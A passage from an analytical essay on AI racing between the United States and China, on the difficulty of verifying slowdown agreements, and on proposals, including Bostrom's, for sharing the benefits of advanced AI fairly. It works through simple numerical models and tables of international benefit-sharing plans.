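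The US and Chinese governments have taken small steps towards cooperating on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a group that supports Trump. By November, Amodei was applauding the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures require little of either government and don't slow AI development. Each side can also easily trust the other to keep to them, because neither would gain much by cheating.

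An agreement to slow development would be much harder, because fear of disaster does not remove distrust. If enmity is 0.1 but each government thinks the other's AI is only half as likely to be safe as its own, they behave as if enmity were 0.55, and the chance of disaster in the blind race is 55 per cent. If they feared disaster so much that enmity fell to zero, the chance would still be 50 per cent. A government that dreads an AI catastrophe has a strong reason to want the more careful country to win, and it will probably think its own country is the more careful one.

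The American and Chinese governments might pause out of self-interest, like the states in Roussel and colleagues' model, but only if their leaders think a catastrophe is likely enough and would be severe enough. Trump's remarks suggest that he worries more about coming second than about a catastrophe. If Chinese leaders thought the American warnings were a trick to keep China behind, they would have little reason to act on them.

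The other difficulty is cheating. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. Common fear without inspections did not prevent cheating on the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in the world. Many of the people working on it believed that the Americans were cheating too. Both sides understood the danger of an escaped plague, but they still suspected each other.

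*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed safely, while people keep access to today's safe applications. Fear of a shared disaster might persuade the United States and China to sign such an agreement, but to keep it, each would need to see what the other was doing. Limits on computing power would probably be the easiest to check, because the largest data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and depend on chips from a handful of manufacturers. Better algorithms, which can produce more capable AI with the same chips, would be much easier to hide.

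## How cooperation relates to fair sharing of the benefits

Even if the United States and China agreed to slow down, and each could verify that the other had, they would still have to decide how to divide the benefits of advanced AI. A promise of fair shares might help them agree to slow down, because a competitor that will do well whoever wins has less reason to race. Cooperation might also make the eventual shares fairer, because more people would have a say in them. Bostrom believes that sharing and cooperation encourage each other in both these ways.

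Cooperation and fair sharing can each occur without the other. Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, agree to split the gains equally between themselves and give nothing to anyone else. Neither minds who wins, so both take every precaution, and the public gets a safe AI but no part of the gains. Or suppose an altruist wins a reckless race by luck and shares the gains with everyone. The gains are then shared fairly, although nobody cooperated.

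### Why cooperation might make the shares fairer

Bostrom's 2014 chapter on collaboration gives five reasons to expect a project with many sponsors to spread its gains more widely than a project with few. Each sponsor will want at least a fair share for itself. A large project has more members with friends and relatives outside it. It is also more likely to include someone who wants to benefit everybody, and more likely to work under public oversight, which makes it harder for a few programmers or investors to keep the gains. Finally, a project that already includes most of humanity can include the rest at little loss to its members. If 90 per cent of people belonged to it, they could raise everyone else to their own level by giving up at most 10 per cent of what they had.

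The fewer people a project represents, the more of its gains it would have to give away for everyone in the world to have an equal share. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, so a joint project between them would have to give away nearly four fifths of its gains. A joint project between four AI companies would have to give away almost all of them.

The chance of including an altruist also depends on who the sponsors are. If each has an independent one in ten chance of being an altruist, two sponsors have a 19 per cent chance of including at least one, and ten have a 65 per cent chance. But developers that cooperate because they already share a purpose probably resemble each other in other ways, so adding another is less likely to bring in new concerns. Bostrom presents the link between cooperation and wide sharing as a tendency, since a small project run by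 an altruist might share more widely than a large one.

### The common good principle

Bostrom's common good principle holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". He wanted developers to accept this norm before anyone was close to superintelligence. He meant the principle to cover the welfare of animals and of any conscious digital minds, and he did not want a developer to substitute its own moral intuitions for those of the wider community. A company could satisfy the principle with a windfall clause. A state could similarly promise that if its economy ever exceeded, say, 90 per cent of world output, it would distribute the excess evenly to everyone.

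Bostrom thought that people could adopt the principle voluntarily at first and later turn it into laws and treaties with verifiable requirements. He preferred this to starting with a joint project, partly because a norm does not speed up AI research. He also thought that a project that could prove its commitment to sharing the benefits with everyone would attract more supporters and fewer enemies.

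The timing matters because most people find it easy to endorse the common good while they have no power to lose. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, one supporter of the principle argued for establishing the expectation before anyone has a strong selfish reason to break it. A commenter in *Superintelligence 28* thought even this was too hopeful, because a party that gained an advantage would not share it with competitors or enemies. The commenter proposed tying the projects together so early that no party could gain the advantage alone.

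Developers have readily endorsed the principle. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers in California, include a version that adds "rather than one state or organization". OpenAI's Charter puts broadly distributed benefits first among its principles, and Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). The two companies still compete. The principle specifies no amounts, recipients or dates, so each company can believe that it would fulfil the principle by winning. A developer that expects its rivals to share less than it would may even race harder because of the principle.

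### What people are owed for bearing the risk

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give more definite arguments for sharing. They ask which considerations should count for more in a world with superintelligence than they do now, whatever the reader's politics, and they do not defend a particular theory of justice.

One argument for sharing the benefits widely is that building superintelligence puts everyone alive at risk, including people who never agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger. The argument holds that fairness requires those who impose a risk on others to compensate them. Nobody can compensate the dead, so everyone who bore the risk should receive part of the gain if things go well.

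They say that her share should be in proportion to the risk but do not calculate one. Suppose that the project has a probability r of killing her, that her life is worth V to her, and that she receives a benefit worth B if the project succeeds. The benefit makes up for the risk if

(1 − r)B = rV.

At a 5 per cent risk, B must be worth a nineteenth as much to her as her life, and at a 20 per cent risk, a quarter as much. Making a developer pay in proportion to the risk it took would therefore give it a reason to be careful, which a flat payment to everyone would not. But somebody would have to estimate that risk after no disaster had happened, which would be difficult.

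Compensating people for a risk is different from getting their consent to it. People who think that nobody may risk a stranger's life for profit will still object if the stranger gets a share. The argument for compensation supports a minimum payment if the project goes ahead, but does not show that it should. However, Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful research. If AI provides cheap medicine to people who bear the risk, for example, they have already received part of their compensation.

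### Sharing as insurance

Self-interest is another argument for sharing the benefits. Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence, and most people value an extra dollar less the richer they are, so before the result is known they should prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of everything. Bostrom suggests that most people would rather have one galaxy than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues extend this to power. They think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

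Suppose Ash has an 80 per cent chance of winning and Birch a 20 per cent chance. Each values a share of the prize at its square root, so a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as all of it. Ash should accept any certain share above 64 per cent, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. Birch should accept anything above 4 per cent. Both would gain from a deal that gave Birch between 4 and 36 per cent and Ash the rest, even if it made the race no safer. If each valued the prize in proportion to its size, Ash would insist on 80 per cent and Birch on 20, and neither would gain from swapping the gamble for a certain share.

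The argument supports sharing among competitors that each have some chance of winning. The girl in Azerbaijan has no chance of winning and nothing to put into the pool, so Ash and Birch gain nothing by insuring her. Bostrom and colleagues admit that AI is less likely to come from some places than from others, which was a small qualification when they wrote. By 2026 a few American companies led the field, with Chinese developers some months behind, and most of the world's people could be fairly sure that the winner would come from another country. Those people's claim to a share has to rest on fairness or generosity.

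### A small part of a very large gain

Sharing generously may cost the winner little if AI makes the world rich enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine 5 per cent of world output paying everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. Paying that to the 7.6 billion people alive in 2017 would have cost $304 trillion. World output that year was about $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. For $304 trillion to be 5 per cent of output, the economy would have to be roughly 75 times its 2017 size by the first measure, or 50 times by the second. The table uses the $81 trillion figure and the 2017 population.

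| World output compared with 2017 | Yearly payment per person from 5% of output | Share of output needed to pay everyone $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $530 | 375% |
| 10 times | $5,300 | 38% |
| 75 times | $40,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 times | $530,000 | 0.4% |

The economy would have to double about six times to reach the required size. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take roughly two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, has argued that after human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month. Dennis and colleagues point out that other economists expect much smaller effects.

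A promise to share a fixed percentage of output could fail people in the years before the economy becomes that large, when they may need the money most. If output had grown tenfold, 5 per cent of it would give everyone $5,300 a year. That would transform life in the poorest countries but would not replace the wages of an American who had lost their job to AI.

In a world that did become that rich, whether the winner shared anything at all would matter more than how much it shared. If a state could give everyone on earth an excellent life by spending 0.1 per cent of its output, going from nothing to 0.1 per cent would matter far more than going from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They suggest it could come about if many people with different values each kept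 some influence, or if a single very powerful party happened to be slightly generous.

Keeping many people influential seems much safer, since nobody could make a single powerful party pay if it changed its mind. This also strengthens Bostrom's hope of including an altruist, because in an economy 75 times larger, one altruist among ten equal partners could pay the whole basic income out of its own share. However, the argument applies only to needs that other people would meet if it were cheap enough, and a government that wanted its opponents to stay poor would refuse to help them however little it cost.

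### Competitors who always want more

Giving the loser a small share of the prize makes a race safer only if teams are satisfied with small shares. The table shows the percentage chance of disaster in the blind race between two teams with capabilities of up to 0.5, if each team cares only about its own share and the winner gives part of the prize to the loser. It compares three kinds of team. The first values a share in proportion to its size, and the second values it at its square root. The third is quickly satisfied and values a share at its tenth root, so 1 per cent of the prize is worth 63 per cent as much as all of it.

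| Loser's share of the prize | Proportional | Square root | Quickly satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 1% | 75 | 72 | 32 |
| 10% | 72 | 63 | 0 |
| 30% | 56 | 28 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A one-tenth share of the prize would completely remove the danger between competitors that are quickly satisfied, but would hardly reduce it between competitors that always want more. These competitors can still agree to be safe, but only if their shares are nearly equal.

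Bostrom names several goals that people could keep advancing with more wealth. People who want to be the richest person in the world cannot all succeed, however much wealth there is. Future wealth may also buy things that today's wealth cannot. A billionaire does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but a digital mind with a thousand times more computing power might experience a thousand times more life. Someone who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible would value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. Bostrom still thinks ordinary selfish people are fairly easy to satisfy. He guesses that most would choose an extra 2,000 years of life for certain over a one in ten chance of 30,000.

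*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that leaders who understood how large the gains could be might care much more about managing the change well than about getting a slightly larger share. But it also describes how resources in space could keep them competing. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so the first country or company to build industry in space could dominate the others without attacking them. If star systems are easy to defend once settled, the first claims could also last indefinitely. A competitor that believed this would expect second place to be permanent. Competitors would have to agree early to share such resources or power, while none of them was sure it could take them all.

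Power is probably the largest difficulty. Money from a rival will not reassure a government that fears being dominated by that rival. The government would want some control over the AI, such as a veto on its most dangerous uses. The claim that people soon have as much power as they want is about typical individuals. It applies least to the heads of AI companies and powerful states, whose cooperation would matter most, because people with a modest appetite for power seldom reach those positions.

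### When developers agree with each other but not with the public

The payment that would reduce a rival's reason to race can be very different from the payment that would be fair to the public. If Ash gives half the prize to Birch, the race is safe, but everyone else gets nothing. If Ash instead divides a tenth of it equally among eight billion people, the 5,000 employees of a losing laboratory will together receive less than a ten-millionth of the prize. They will have almost as much reason to race as before, unless they care about the other recipients.

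Members of the public might still prefer an agreement between developers that gave them no share of the benefits. Suppose someone rates a disaster at 0 points, a safe AI that enriches only its developers at 60, and a safe AI whose gains reach everyone at 100. Assume also that an agreement would remove all the risk, and that competition would spread the gains if the race ended safely. This person should prefer the agreement to an open race if the race has more than a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If they expected to live quite well under the developers and rated that outcome at 90, they should prefer the agreement at any risk above 10 per cent. People who agree about the danger of the race may therefore disagree about whether developers should cooperate, because they disagree about how bad concentrated power would be.

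Bostrom distinguishes the problem of controlling advanced AI from the *political problem* of ensuring that the people it empowers use it for the common good. He feared that close competition would harm safety, but he also thought it made one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits. Cooperation that relieves the pressure to hurry could therefore make a monopoly more likely.

Such a monopoly might be hard to undo. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or the wider elite. AI that replaced workers would also shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. If rulers no longer needed the public as workers or soldiers, the public would have little to bargain with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries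 and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Those measures would limit any one group's power but could also keep more competitors close to the front of the race.

Shared purpose among developers does not ensure that the benefits are shared fairly, because their shared values may be unusual. Two founders who both wanted to fill the galaxy with digital minds would have very little enmity towards each other, but they might share few values with anyone else.

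Bostrom's main reply is public oversight. He wants outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans and goals, which a developer can reveal without publishing its algorithms. The people who have a say in the goals do not have to do the research. In principle, he writes, all of humanity could sponsor a project through the United Nations General Assembly while a single scientist did the work. Laboratories could likewise merge their research while a public body decided its purpose.

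Oversight by one government would be a poor substitute. It might secure the benefits for only one country, and a political elite might keep them from that country's citizens. Bostrom thinks a national monopoly would be worse than control by unaccountable altruists who made sure everyone benefited. However, it is hard to know in advance whether people are altruistic.

Outsiders could also receive a share of the benefits without a vote. OpenAI's non-profit, for example, is meant to use its stake in the company to benefit humanity. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* considers letting investors around the world own part of the companies that build AGI. The paper acknowledges that no arrangement can fully achieve fair sharing, safety, international cooperation and its other goals at once. Open investment would give many people a stake, but in proportion to what they could afford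 to invest, so a pension fund would gain much more than a villager.

Governments could also use antitrust law to secure a public share. Competitors that want to slow down together may need an exemption, and a government could grant it on the condition that they set aside part of their future gains for the public. The government would then have their commitment before they became too powerful to refuse.

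### International proposals

Many countries will have no AI company to tax or supervise. Proposals for international benefit-sharing would give them part of the gains through treaties, funds or aid. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a leading country or company could share: the means to develop AI, such as computing power and training; access to finished systems; and money. Some proposals would share only with recipients that accept safety rules or stay out of the race, while others set no conditions.

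*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. One of the more concrete plans it cites is a multinational AGI consortium, first proposed in 2023, in which one international body would be the only developer of advanced AI and member states would share the benefits. Investors and lenders could also fund international payments. Clare, Manning and Dennis's article *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, which is shorter than the study of the same title, mentions an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

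| Plan | Who would receive what | In return for | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI consortium | Member states share the benefits of one joint project | Stopping their own advanced AI development | Racing and fairness | Proposed |
| Bargain modelled on "Atoms for Peace" | Member states get peaceful uses of AI | Developing AI safely and not spreading dangerous models | Racing and fairness | Proposed |
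| Payments to states behind the frontier | Those states get money and useful technology | Not pursuing risky development | Racing | Proposed |
| Global fund or AI Growth Bond | People in many countries get dividends | Nothing | Fairness | Proposed |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Poorer countries get infrastructure, products and services | No stated restraint | Fairness, and Chinese influence | Announced in 2023 |
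| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | Developing countries get training and access | No stated restraint | Fairness, and American influence | $100 million pledged in 2024 |

Neither government programme pays anyone to slow down. The American pledge was also small, at less than two cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states can discuss benefit-sharing, but the dialogue has no fund to distribute.

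Some sharing of AI's benefits is a way for countries to compete. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered a programme to export packages of American AI technology to allies and partners. Clare and colleagues report that people now associated with the administration had described access to American AI as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that competition between the United States and China strongly affects how AI's benefits spread. Poorer countries may gain when the two compete to supply them, but this kind of sharing does not reduce either supplier's reasons to race.

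Plans to share AI's benefits fairly would usually benefit different countries from plans to slow a race. Fair sharing would favour the poorest countries, most of which have no prospect of building advanced AI, while slowing a race requires the leader to offer something to its nearest competitor, which may already be rich. Commercial sales do not reach both groups either. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries but not in China or Russia. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States had a commanding lead, it might share some benefits with rival states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be one of the most politically difficult forms of sharing.

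What the leader shares also matters. Dennis and colleagues warn that giving a laggard AI technology could bring it close enough to win and draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Under Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader releases only older discoveries at a controlled pace to try to prevent this. Sharing money carries less of this risk, although a government could spend it on chips.

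Benefit-sharing can also help to enforce safety rules. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues note that protection from an AI disaster reaches every country, including those that did nothing to provide it, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. No one can withhold that protection from a country that refuses to cooperate, but the leading states can withhold access to their AI.

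The same power lets them coerce recipients. A country that has built its hospitals and schools around foreign AI is in a weak position if the supplier threatens to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues also describe conditions that would keep recipients dependent, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use the provider's cloud service. Blomquist and colleagues add that a few powerful states may end up making safety decisions, and that their rules could hold back development elsewhere. For such a bargain to be fair, recipients must help set its terms.

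A fund could encourage cooperation and share the benefits fairly by paying each country that accepts limits on AI development, and inspections to check them, in proportion to its population. India and China would receive the largest payments, and poor countries would receive the most relative to their incomes. If an American winner put half the prize into the fund, China would receive about 8.5 per cent of the prize and the United States would end up with about 52 per cent. That might satisfy a Chinese government that mainly wanted prosperity for its people, but it would do little to satisfy one that wanted equality with the United States.
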